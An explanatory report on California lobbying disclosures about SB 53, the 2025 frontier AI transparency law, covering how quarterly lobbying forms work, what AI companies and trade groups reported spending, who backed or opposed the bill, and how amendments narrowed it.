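# California lobbying disclosures on SB 53 in 2025

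## SB 53 and how California lobbying reports work

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. AI companies, trade associations and advocacy groups lobbied on the bill. California requires those who pay for lobbying above certain thresholds to report it every quarter to the Secretary of State, who publishes the reports in an online database, Cal-Access. The reports show who lobbied on SB 53 and how much each filer spent on lobbying the state in total, but not how much anyone spent on SB 53, because the forms do not require that figure.

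### The law and its passage

The act covers companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Most duties apply to large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary of the final text for senators, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, any covered developer must publish a transparency report, which can be shorter if the company meets only the computing threshold.

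Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The act bars them from silencing or punishing employees who disclose dangers to the authorities. A large developer that breaks the publication rules or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

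Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, the Assembly passed a later version on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 on 13 September. The bill reached the governor on 23 September, and he signed it on 29 September. Legislators amended it seven times, according to the dated history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The Assembly vote on SB 53 was 59–7, though published accounts disagree. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), the official record, lists 59 members by name in favour and seven against. LegiScan has the same result, with 14 members not voting. The Senate's analysts gave the vote as 45–7 but added that the roll call was not yet available. The law firm Fisher Phillips also printed 45–7 in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and other accounts have 57–7.

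### Who has to file, and when

California's Political Reform Act, which voters adopted in 1974, requires lobbying reports. The Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the act, defines a lobbyist as someone who receives $2,000 or more in a calendar month to communicate with state officials to influence legislation or agency decisions, or an employee whose principal duty is such communication. Alliance for Justice (2023), which advises nonprofit groups, puts the threshold for employees at a third of their working time in a month, or about 45 hours for someone full-time.

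An organisation that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm is a lobbyist employer. Lobbyists, lobbying firms and lobbyist employers must all file registration forms. An organisation with neither a lobbyist nor a firm does not register, but it must file a report for any quarter in which it spends $5,000 or more on influencing the state, for example on advertisements that urge voters to call their legislators.

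Anyone below those thresholds has nothing to file. A small advocacy group could have written letters and visited a few offices about SB 53 without appearing in Cal-Access, so a group's absence is weak evidence that it didn't try to influence the bill.

Registered filers report every quarter, whether or not they lobbied. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) lists the deadlines as 30 April, 31 July, 31 October and 31 January, each a month after the quarter ends. The July–September quarter matters most for SB 53 because it included all the Assembly's hearings, the last four rounds of amendments, the final votes in both houses and the signature. Filers had until 31 October, a month after the bill became law, to disclose what they had paid for lobbying that quarter.

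The 1974 act originally required monthly reports while the legislature was in session. Legislators switched to quarterly filing in 1979 through a bill the Commission sponsored to reduce lobbyists' paperwork, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 459* (2021).

### What goes on the forms

A lobbyist employer, such as an AI company with its own staff in Sacramento, files Form 635. The form begins with the activity description, a list of the bills and agency actions the filer lobbied on that quarter. The filer then reports its payments in the categories given in the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Other Payments to Influence Fact Sheet*: payments to lobbying firms, payments to its own lobbyists, activity expenses, and "other payments to influence". Activity expenses are mostly gifts and hospitality for officials and their families, such as the $9.50 get-well basket for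 a senator's daughter in the Commission's sample entry.

The figure for in-house pay is partly an estimate. Employers report only the share of a salary that is for state lobbying, and the Fair Political Practices Commission lets them work out that share from past records. In the manual's sample memo, an accounting office uses last year's timesheets to decide to report 75 per cent of its lobbyist's pay for three quarters and 10 per cent for the fourth. Other employees' pay is reported, under "other payments", only if they spend at least 10 per cent of their paid time in a month on lobbying. A chief executive who spent one day of the month meeting legislators would fall below that threshold, so the company would report none of the executive's salary.

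"Other payments" also include overhead, advertising and money for a lobbying coalition, a group whose members pool funds to lobby. The member lists the coalition and the amount on an attachment, and the coalition files its own Form 635. When "other payments" to a single recipient reach $2,500 in a quarter, the filer must itemise them on another attachment, Form 640.

Lobbying firms file Form 625 each quarter, with an entry for every client, including those that paid nothing. Each entry lists the bills on which the firm lobbied for that client, the fees, any reimbursed expenses and a total. Firms report only fees for state lobbying. If a client pays $50,000, of which $15,000 is for lobbying the state legislature, $10,000 for lobbying Congress and $25,000 for a court case, the firm reports $15,000.

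Both forms also have a running total that starts on 1 January of the first year of the two-year legislative session, or in the quarter when the filer first qualified, if that was later. The total in the last report for 2025 is the filer's spending for that year, but the total in any 2026 report combines spending from both years.

These numbers can change after they first appear, because filers correct their reports on Form 690 and Cal-Access totals are updated as the corrections come in. Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms exceeded $91 million in Q3* (2025) therefore gives the date its data was collected, 3 November 2025. It also includes a warning that badly formatted entries can go unnoticed when figures are extracted from the database.

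Penalties for late filing are light and slow to arrive. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Third Quarter Update 2025* (2025) lists three fines for late employer reports, all against organisations registered for the 2019–20 session. The largest is $2,098.

### What the forms leave out

The main difficulty with Form 625 is that it doesn't show how much of a client's payment went to lobbying on each bill. In the Commission's sample form, a fictional firm receives $9,000 from an association for which it lobbied on three bills, and $10,000 from a company for which it lobbied on two. Both clients' lists include AB 268. The firm's work on that bill might account for a few dollars of the $19,000 or nearly all of it, and the form would look the same. An employer's report has the same problem on a larger scale because its total also includes salaries, overhead and advertising.

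Filers also do not have to state their position on a bill, so supporters and opponents of SB 53 would both enter "SB 53". To find a filer's position, one has to check letters, public statements and the lists of supporters and opponents in legislative analyses.

An entry for SB 53 is still informative because the Fair Political Practices Commission allows filers to list only what they "actively lobbied", not bills they merely watched. A filer has actively lobbied a bill if its own people or its lobbying firm spoke or wrote directly to an official to influence the outcome, or if the filer told them to.

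A search of lobbying reports for "SB 53" can miss lobbying on the bill, because a filer may describe a bill specifically instead of giving its number. It can also return lobbying on a different bill. California restarts its bill numbers with each two-year session, so an "SB 53" in a report from 2023 or 2024 is not Wiener's bill. The reporting period on the form shows which bill the filer meant.

Adding totals from different reports can count the same money twice. If a company pays its own lobbyist $50,000 in a quarter and a lobbying firm $30,000, the company's Form 635 shows $80,000, and the firm's Form 625 shows the same $30,000 as income. The two reports add up to $110,000, which is $30,000 more than the company spent. Coalitions create the same problem because a member reports what it paid in and the coalition reports what it paid out.

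The employer report is the one to use for a company's total spending. The firm report helps to show which firm did the work and on which bills. Totals drawn only from firm reports are too low. For example, the $91 million that Capitol Weekly counted for July to September 2025 leaves out the wages and expenses of in-house lobbyists.

### The reform that has not taken effect

Legislators have already tried to fill some of these gaps. An early version of SB 459, which Senator Ben Allen carried in the 2021–22 session, would have required lobbying firms and their employers to name every bill on which they lobbied and give the client's public position on each, from "support" to "oppose unless amended". Filers with more than $15,000 of lobbying in a month would have had to report monthly and divide the cost of lobbying advertisements among the bills concerned, giving an approximate cost per bill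 for that type of spending. According to the Assembly Committee on Elections, Allen argued that the July–September reports arrive only after legislators and the governor have decided which bills become law.

The monthly reports drew the strongest opposition. The California council of the Service Employees International Union, itself a lobbyist employer, told the committee that it could not compile accurate figures in the two weeks allowed. It did not object to disclosing its positions, but it wanted penalties only for deliberate or repeated mistakes. The California Legislature's *SB 459* (2022) records the Institute of Governmental Advocates' objection that the existing reports already gave the public detailed financial information.

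The version that passed dropped the monthly reports and the duty to state a position on every bill. According to the Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis*, filers will have to identify each bill they lobbied on, but will give a position only on bills that their advertisements clearly refer to. Spending $5,000 or more on such advertisements in a quarter will require a report within 72 hours.

An employer that hires a new lobbying firm in the last 60 days of the session, and pays or promises it $5,000 or more, must also report within 48 hours what it is paying and which bills the firm will work on. In 2025 that window would have opened in mid-July, while SB 53 was still in the Assembly's committees. If a company had reported hiring a firm for SB 53 alone, the public would have learned before the final vote how much it was paying to lobby on that bill.

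Newsom signed SB 459 into law on 30 September 2022 (LegiScan, *CA SB459*, 2022). In a press release, the bill's sponsor, California Common Cause, promised "an unprecedented level of transparency" (*Newsom Signs Bill Shining Light on Statewide Lobbying Activity*, 2022). But the new duties do not begin until one year after the Secretary of State certifies a replacement for Cal-Access, which has not yet happened. Auditing may be another obstacle, because the Franchise Tax Board, which conducts most audits of lobbying reports, warned that it lacked the staff for its existing audits, let alone for the additional disclosures.

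So the old rules governed every report on SB 53, and they still applied in late 2026. The Fair Political Practices Commission listed several lobbying bills in a 2026 update, including one to stop lobbyist employers from faking public support. None of the listed bills would require reports to give an amount or a position for each bill.

The database has not changed either. A 2016 law called for a replacement system by 2019. *Secretary of State's Quarterly Status Report* (California Secretary of State, 2026), dated 15 July, listed the project as still in development and testing, with a launch planned for November. Shortly before the 16 November deadline, the office postponed the launch again, to 16 February, citing unfinished software (Lathan, 2026, *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years*). The projected cost has reached $92 million. Old filings will move to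 the new system, but users will no longer look them up form by form (California Secretary of State, *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System (CARS) Go-Live Updates*). If the Secretary of State certifies the system on the day it opens, SB 459 will take effect in February 2028.

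## What companies and advocacy groups reported spending in 2025

Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying California's state government in 2025, and Google spent more than $3.5 million. Anthropic and OpenAI, which focus on AI, reported more than $200,000 and more than $155,000, respectively. These figures come from *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, which the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters published in March 2026, after the deadline for the last 2025 reports. They cover each company's lobbying on all subjects, not just SB 53, which was one of more than 50 bills on regulating AI in the 2025–26 session.

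### Totals by filer

A month before CalMatters, the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reported slightly different totals of nearly $5 million for Meta and more than $3 million for Google. The two sets are compatible, since a Meta total of $4.7 million, for example, would fit both, as would any Google total above $3.5 million. The Daily Journal's reporter called his check a quick review and published it 11 days after the filing deadline. CalMatters' figures are better to use because they are later and more precise.

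The best figures for the trade associations cover only January to June. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) takes them from state filings. It covers TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represent large technology firms, and Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund. It also includes the American Innovators Network, a new coalition of AI startups led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator.

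| Filer | Reported amount | Period in 2025 | Bills it is known to have lobbied on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least $4.6 million | Full year | AB 1064 | CalMatters; bill from Daily Journal |
| Google | More than $3.5 million | Full year | AB 1064 | CalMatters; bill from Daily Journal |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 | Full year | Not reported | CalMatters |
| Anthropic | More than $200,000 | Full year | Not reported | CalMatters |
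| TechEquity | Nearly $200,000 | Full year | Not reported | CalMatters |
| OpenAI | More than $155,000 | Full year | Not reported | CalMatters |
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | January–June | AB 1064, SB 243 | Lima-Strong |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | January–June | AB 1064, SB 243 | Lima-Strong |
| Common Sense Media | More than $94,000 | January–June | AB 1064 | Lima-Strong |
| CCIA | $60,000 | January–June | AB 1064, SB 243 | Lima-Strong |
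| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | January–June | AB 1064, SB 243 | Lima-Strong |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | January–June | AB 1064, SB 243 | Lima-Strong |

AB 1064 and SB 243 were bills on companion chatbots. None of these three articles reports that a filer listed SB 53, names the lobbying firms that filers hired, or breaks the totals down by quarter. The lack of any mention of SB 53 is weak evidence that filers left it out, since Lima-Strong was writing about chatbots and the Daily Journal about AB 1064's author, and neither had much reason to look for it. Someone would need to check the 2025 activity descriptions to find out whether any filer listed SB 53.

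Meta's 2025 total was its highest since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010, and about 30 times OpenAI's. Anthropic reported lobbying spending in California for the first time. TechNet and Chamber of Progress each spent more in the first half of 2025 than OpenAI did all year. Doubling their half-year figures would probably understate their annual totals, because the busiest weeks of the legislative session came after June.

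The table's rows don't sum to a reliable total because they cover different periods and may count some of the same money twice, for example if Andreessen Horowitz paid into the American Innovators Network for state lobbying. A company's own total can also understate the lobbying done on its behalf, since a trade association it helps fund may be lobbying on the same bills.

Groups that favoured AI regulation also spent money. TechEquity, a nonprofit, spent about as much in the year as Anthropic, although CalMatters describes the money as going to "state issue advocacy", which may not match the lobbying total on an employer report. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Tech Oversight California together reported about $95,500 for the first half of the year. The four trade groups reported roughly five times as much for all the bills they lobbied on.

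There are no published spending totals for the three groups that sponsored SB 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists as a source of the bill. The Tech Oversight Project, the parent organisation of Tech Oversight California, described Encode as a three-person organisation in its newsletter *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* A group that small might fall below the reporting thresholds, or it might have filed reports that no journalist has added up.

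The Tech Oversight Project reported much larger figures for the same companies. It reported that Meta spent $13.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025 and had 86 lobbyists, but that was federal lobbying, which California's rules do not cover, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Rules*, so it doesn't belong in a state total. The group's figure for OpenAI, $1.7 million in six months, can't be state lobbying either, because OpenAI's California total for the full year was about a tenth of that.

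### Reading one employer report

Readers can learn little about any one bill from a lobbying report's total, as Chamber of Progress's report for January to March 2026 (filing number 3140605) shows. California Target Book's *AB 1883 Workplace surveillance tools* (2026) includes it in a list of employer reports that mention AB 1883, with the activity description from each. SB 53 was already law by then and Chamber of Progress did not list it, but the same filing rules had applied in 2025.

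The activity description begins with the word "Legislature", followed by 45 bill numbers without titles and in no obvious order. AB 1883 is the fortieth. The quarter's lobbying also included a matter unrelated to a bill, listed after the bills as "Single Firm Conduct and Mergers and Acquisitions" under the Law Revision Commission, a state body that recommends changes to the law.

The report's payment lines give combined totals for everything in that description. California Target Book's list leaves out the amounts, but Chamber of Progress spent an average of just under $100,000 a quarter in the first half of 2025. If it spent $100,000 in this quarter, the amount spent on AB 1883, or on any of the other 44 bills, could be anywhere from a few dollars to $100,000.

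Dividing the money equally would give about $2,200 per bill, but there is no reason to think Chamber of Progress divided its work equally. It might have sent a single letter about one bill and negotiated for weeks over another. The average also depends on how many bills are listed. If the organisation had written one letter on each of 55 more bills, the average would fall to $1,000, even if its work on AB 1883 had stayed the same.

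Spending on a bill is easier to estimate when a report lists fewer bills. The California Automatic Vendor's Council named only AB 1883 in its report for the same quarter, so its total should be close to what it spent on that bill.

A company that lobbied on SB 53 can't have reported spending more on the bill than its total for 2025. That limit is not much more than $155,000 for OpenAI and, if CalMatters rounded to the nearest convenient figure, a little over $200,000 for Anthropic. Meta's limit is at least $4.6 million, which is too high to tell us much about its spending on SB 53.

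The July–September reports would give a tighter limit because their running totals cover only January to September. Newsom had signed SB 53 by October, so company spending from then on could not have affected whether it passed.

Some descriptions of lobbying are too vague to tie to a specific bill. CalMatters describes Google's lobbying as related to "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence", which could cover SB 53 or dozens of other bills. Boeing's report for early 2026 lists "Artificial Intelligence" separately from its bill numbers.

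### AB 1064 and the rise in late 2025

Spending by both Meta and Google jumped in the second half of 2025, according to the Daily Journal, and a rough calculation suggests that the increase was large. The Tech Oversight Project estimated that big technology companies and their associations spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying in Sacramento from January to June. Meta and Google together spent at least $8.1 million over the year. Even if all $2.5 million had been theirs, they would have spent $5.6 million from July to December, more than twice as much. The true increase could be smaller, because the estimate is a minimum from a group that was campaigning against these companies and doesn't list the filers it covers.

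SB 53 is an obvious explanation because it went through the Assembly in those months, but AB 1064 was moving at the same time, and both companies listed it in their reports. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit exchanges with them. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) records that the Senate narrowed the bill considerably, removing several provisions that opponents had objected to.

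Companies had commercial reasons to keep fighting the narrower version. Aodhan Downey of CCIA told Lima-Strong that its "subjective" standards, such as a restriction on chatbots that put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy, could expose companies to many lawsuits. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, argued that its definition of a companion chatbot was broad enough to cover educational software. Several industry groups instead backed SB 243 after its author weakened it. That bill required companies to tell users when they were talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who expressed suicidal thoughts.

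Bauer-Kahan has said that social media companies spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session to fight her. The Daily Journal's reporter found the number hard to verify, though he thought the companies' totals gave her claim some support. July–September reports don't separate that week from the rest of the quarter, and the law that would require employers to disclose late hires within 48 hours had not taken effect. She was wrong that the spending kept AB 1064 from reaching the governor's desk. Newsom vetoed the bill in October, saying its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors using AI.

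Advertising provides more direct evidence of spending against AB 1064. Lima-Strong found that the American Innovators Network had spent more than $50,000 on more than 90 digital advertisements aimed at California politics over about three months. This exceeded the lobbying spending it had reported for the first half of the year. More than two dozen of the advertisements attacked AB 1064, and dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet spent about $10,000 on advertisements against AB 1064. Some of this spending may also appear in the groups' third-quarter lobbying reports, which include advertising meant to influence legislation.

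The dates could help separate spending on the two bills. AB 1064 was still awaiting Newsom's decision in October, after he had signed SB 53. If Meta's or Google's spending stayed high from October to December, it could be partly due to AB 1064 but not to the campaign over SB 53's passage. The published totals aren't detailed enough to test this.

Other legislation probably also contributed. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) links the record lobbying to efforts to limit AI regulation generally and to shape about half a dozen data centre bills. AB 1064 very likely accounts for part of the rise at Meta and Google, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

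### Campaign contributions and behested payments

Lobbying accounted for less than half of the political money that technology companies spent in California in 2025. CalMatters counted more than $39 million from AI and cryptocurrency companies, including lobbying, campaign contributions and payments to nonprofits at officials' request. Its lobbying totals for Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase add up to about $9 million. Oil and gas companies spent a similar overall amount to the AI and cryptocurrency companies, but almost $34 million of it went to lobbying and $5.3 million to campaigns.

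The largest single item was the $20 million Meta moved into a new political committee in July 2025, while SB 53 was in the Assembly, to support candidates who wanted fewer AI regulations. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* identifies the committee as Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. A month later, Meta gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties. Meta told CalMatters that its money was meant to help elect candidates of either party who "support and defend the American tech industry".

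Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to another committee, California Leads, which still had more than $9.5 million at the end of the year. Such committees can spend unlimited amounts on advertisements and mailings if they don't coordinate with a candidate, whereas an individual can give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election. Much of the money was for the 2026 elections. By late October 2026, technology interests had supplied at least 20 per cent of contributions to outside groups active in legislative races, according to Johnson and Kimelman.

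Such money might still affect votes on bills. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, told CalMatters that legislators worry a company with a large political fund will use it against them. That is plausible, and lobbying reports would not show the effect. But legislators passed SB 53 by large majorities about two months after Meta's transfer, so any fear of the committee did not stop this bill. Jim Ross, a campaign consultant, pointed out that $39 million is not a huge sum in statewide politics.

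Behested payments are smaller. Google made only one in 2025, giving $10,000 to a nonprofit in June at the request of Wiener, SB 53's author, shortly after the Senate had passed the bill. That was less than 0.3 per cent of what Google spent on lobbying that year. Wiener's office did not respond to CalMatters' questions about the payment.

Meta made 34 behested payments totaling $1,245,000 at the request of officials including Newsom and legislators of both parties. Newsom's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, said the contributions were public and "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making". By then, Newsom had signed SB 53 and vetoed AB 1064.

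## Who supported and opposed SB 53, and how the bill changed

Anthropic was the only large AI developer to endorse SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European commitments. Meta gave qualified approval after the final votes, and Google took no public position. The main technology trade associations opposed the bill. These positions come from letters, public statements and legislative analyses because lobbying reports do not include them.

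Legislators narrowed the bill considerably in late August and early September 2025. Committee staff wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, but the public record does not show who drafted any of them.

### The AI companies

Anthropic worked on the bill before endorsing it. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the company had provided technical assistance. The outlet reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates, but did not report whether the firm worked on SB 53. The firm's quarterly reports should list the bills it lobbied on for Anthropic.

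Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), it argued that the bill would legally require practices that leading developers already followed, such as publishing safety frameworks, and that without a law, competition might push them to disclose less. Anthropic preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them, and it liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than technical mandates.

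Anthropic also wanted developers to disclose more about their tests, and regulators to have the power to update the rules. The amendments had just cut the bill back on both points. This suggests Anthropic did not ask for those cuts, though its public statement is weak evidence of what it requested in private.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), does not name SB 53, but the bill was then before the Assembly. Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that federal agencies, unlike states, could run tests that need classified expertise, and that inconsistent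 state rules would help Chinese competitors.

OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to federal testing, so it would probably have qualified under its own proposal. An early September article in Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, described the proposal as a free pass to ignore California's rules. It quoted Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". OpenAI is not on any of the official lists of opponents.

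Meta's approval of SB 53 came late. On 23 September, ten days after the final vote, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025) reported that Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan had called the bill "a step in that direction", meaning towards balanced regulation, but said it could be improved. When Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Neither statement shows what Meta's lobbyists had asked for while legislators could still change the text.

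Google was silent on the bill but may not have been neutral. It helps fund Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53, although an association's position does not prove what each backer wants. Wiener told Zeff that some large AI companies did not support the bill but were "not at war with it".

### The opponents' case

SB 53 had six registered opponents on 16 July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed the bill unless it was amended, a position that leaves room to negotiate with the bill's author.

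By 11 September, nine groups opposed SB 53 outright, after the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation joined the list. No group had left the list after the amendments, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some might not have had time to update their positions.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet jointly made the best arguments against the bill. They objected that it selected developers by size when the danger comes from what a model can do. They thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build a dangerous model, and most of the bill's duties would not apply to such a company. The expert working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The criticism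 is fair, but a law based on risk would probably cover more companies, including startups that could least afford to comply.

The coalition also raised a security concern, writing in July that publishing detailed cybersecurity practices would be like a bank putting the location of its cameras online. It wanted the bill to make clear that a developer was not responsible for a model after an unrelated company had modified it. It saw no reason for special whistleblower rules for one industry, especially rules that depended on an employee's judgment of what counted as a "substantial danger".

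Chamber of Progress argued that developers would spend time planning for speculative misuse instead of dealing with demonstrable harms. Its letter also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the July text, which based its threshold on the number of computing operations. The committee's analyses include no argument from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. After the signing, its chief executive, Ahmad Thomas, said only that new laws should not place "undue burdens" on innovative companies.

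### The sponsors' case

The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, wrote a letter with other advocacy groups that based the case for SB 53 on the working group's report. The report had recommended publishing safety practices, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and SB 53 would do all three. Developers had warned that their systems could pose serious risks and had made voluntary commitments to manage them, but they did not have to tell the public how they did so. The sponsors thought the added burden would be small, since the bill let companies choose their own safety standards and covered only those that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

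Critics could also use that last point, because the bill might change little if the largest companies already did most of what it required. The sponsors answered that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it likes. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, includes a statement in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

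The committee's list of supporters grew from 40 entries in July to 56 in September. Encode appeared three times in each version, under different names. Supporters included the University of California, Common Sense Media, the state council of the Service Employees International Union and many small AI safety groups. Anthropic and the California Federation of Labor Unions were among the September additions. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses also listed the California Democratic Party as a supporter.

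### The July and September texts

The table compares the bill as the Assembly's privacy committee amended it in July with the version that became law.

| Provision | July 2025 | After 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated knowing violation that creates a serious risk | $1 million per violation, depending on severity |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
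| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and also contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who deal with catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Theft of or tampering with model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) | Developer must report any case | Developer must report only cases that result in death or injury |
| Model first reaches a dangerous capability | Developer must report it | No duty to report |
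| Risk assessments of models used internally | Developer must publish them | Developer sends confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney General can issue regulations | Department of Technology can only advise the legislature |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million, with lighter duties below it |
| Local rules on frontier models | No restriction | State law pre-empts them |

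The first changes came on 29 August, when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private whether bills advance. Transformer reported that these amendments removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold. The cuts to whistleblower protection and incident reporting followed on 5 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Two of the best-known cuts removed the audits and the $10 million penalty, which the privacy committee had added less than two months earlier, in July. Before then, the bill had left the size of the penalty blank. The committee's staff had argued strongly for audits, comparing companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams.

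The cut in penalties was also smaller than it looks. The July text already capped the fine for a first violation at $1 million, even if the developer knew about it and it created a serious risk. It capped the fine at $10,000 for an unknowing violation that put nobody in danger, such as publishing a report late, and gave first-time offenders 30 days to fix the mistake. The final text has a single cap of $1 million, and the business coalition complained in September that it gave companies no right to correct errors. Compared with the July text, the maximum fine is therefore much lower for a large developer that repeatedly endangers people, but could in theory be higher for one that files a document late.

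### Did lobbying cause the changes?

The clearest evidence that it did is the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which introduces its list of changes with the words "To address opposition concerns". The list includes every cut in the table except the duty to report dangerous capabilities. But the committee did not say who asked for each change.

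In its July letter, the coalition named six things that a safety plan should not have to cover: blackmail, theft by deception, cyber threats, federal operations, publicly available data and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The final definition of catastrophic risk excludes versions of the last three but still covers the first three. The coalition also wanted simpler, unified definitions, less power for the Attorney General and permission to use existing model documentation as transparency reports. It got all three, and in September it thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements". So many matches between the coalition's requests and the final bill are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

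But legislators rejected some of the coalition's main requests. They raised the revenue threshold instead of removing it, and they did not give companies the 60 days the coalition wanted for correcting violations. On contractors, legislators went further than the coalition had suggested in its letter, dropping them altogether. The coalition had objected to defining contractors as employees, but it suggested that a new term, "covered person", could protect both groups.

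Sunny Gandhi of Encode offered a possible explanation, telling the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they could suffer if too many insiders could reveal proprietary information. Gandhi was well placed to know because Encode sponsored the bill, but he did not name the companies.

There is weaker evidence that the coalition influenced the removal of the audit requirement. Its July letter addressed the bill as it stood before the committee added the requirement, and its September letter came after the requirement had been removed. Any request to remove it probably came in between, in meetings or in letters that are not public. The requirement had also met a practical objection from commenters on the working group's draft report, who warned that AI auditing was still immature. The committee had delayed the requirement until 2030 for that reason.

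Cost may explain some of the other changes. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year to carry out the bill. That expense would have been a reason to move incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and drop the Attorney General's power to issue regulations, even without lobbying.

Newsom's office probably also influenced the changes, since Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last bill and could veto this one. Mebust said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and confirmed that Wiener had talked to TechNet. Wiener told Zeff that he had followed the path the governor laid out "in order to come to an agreement".

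In May 2026, Lehane said that he and OpenAI's other lobbyists had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that no one had "an outsized seat at this table". Lehane and the governor's office each had an interest in giving the account they did.

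The final text contains a limited version of what Lehane had requested. The Office of Emergency Services can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as an alternative way to comply, if they are at least as strict. The final text does not accept the EU code or a simple agreement with a federal agency. The July text had no provision for alternative compliance. The business coalition had also suggested using national or international benchmarks, so the idea may not have come from OpenAI.

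The records that could show who made the edits are not public. When the Public Press asked, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions", and Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but no communications with Wiener or his staff. It relied on an exemption that allows, but does not require, it to withhold such records.

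Industry objections very likely produced many of the narrower definitions. There is little evidence beyond the committee's general statement that they also led to the changes to the audits and the lower maximum penalty. No evidence links a particular company's lobbying payments to a particular edit.

### The dispute over the final text

Some of the bill's supporters criticized it sharply. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, remained on the September list of supporters. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that if this was the only AI safety law California ever passed, it was "nowhere near good enough". Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network said the narrower definition of a whistleblower threatened transparency.

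The law's whistleblower protections leave out many people who might notice a problem. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the Public Press. The privacy committee confirmed that the act does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who test models by attacking them.

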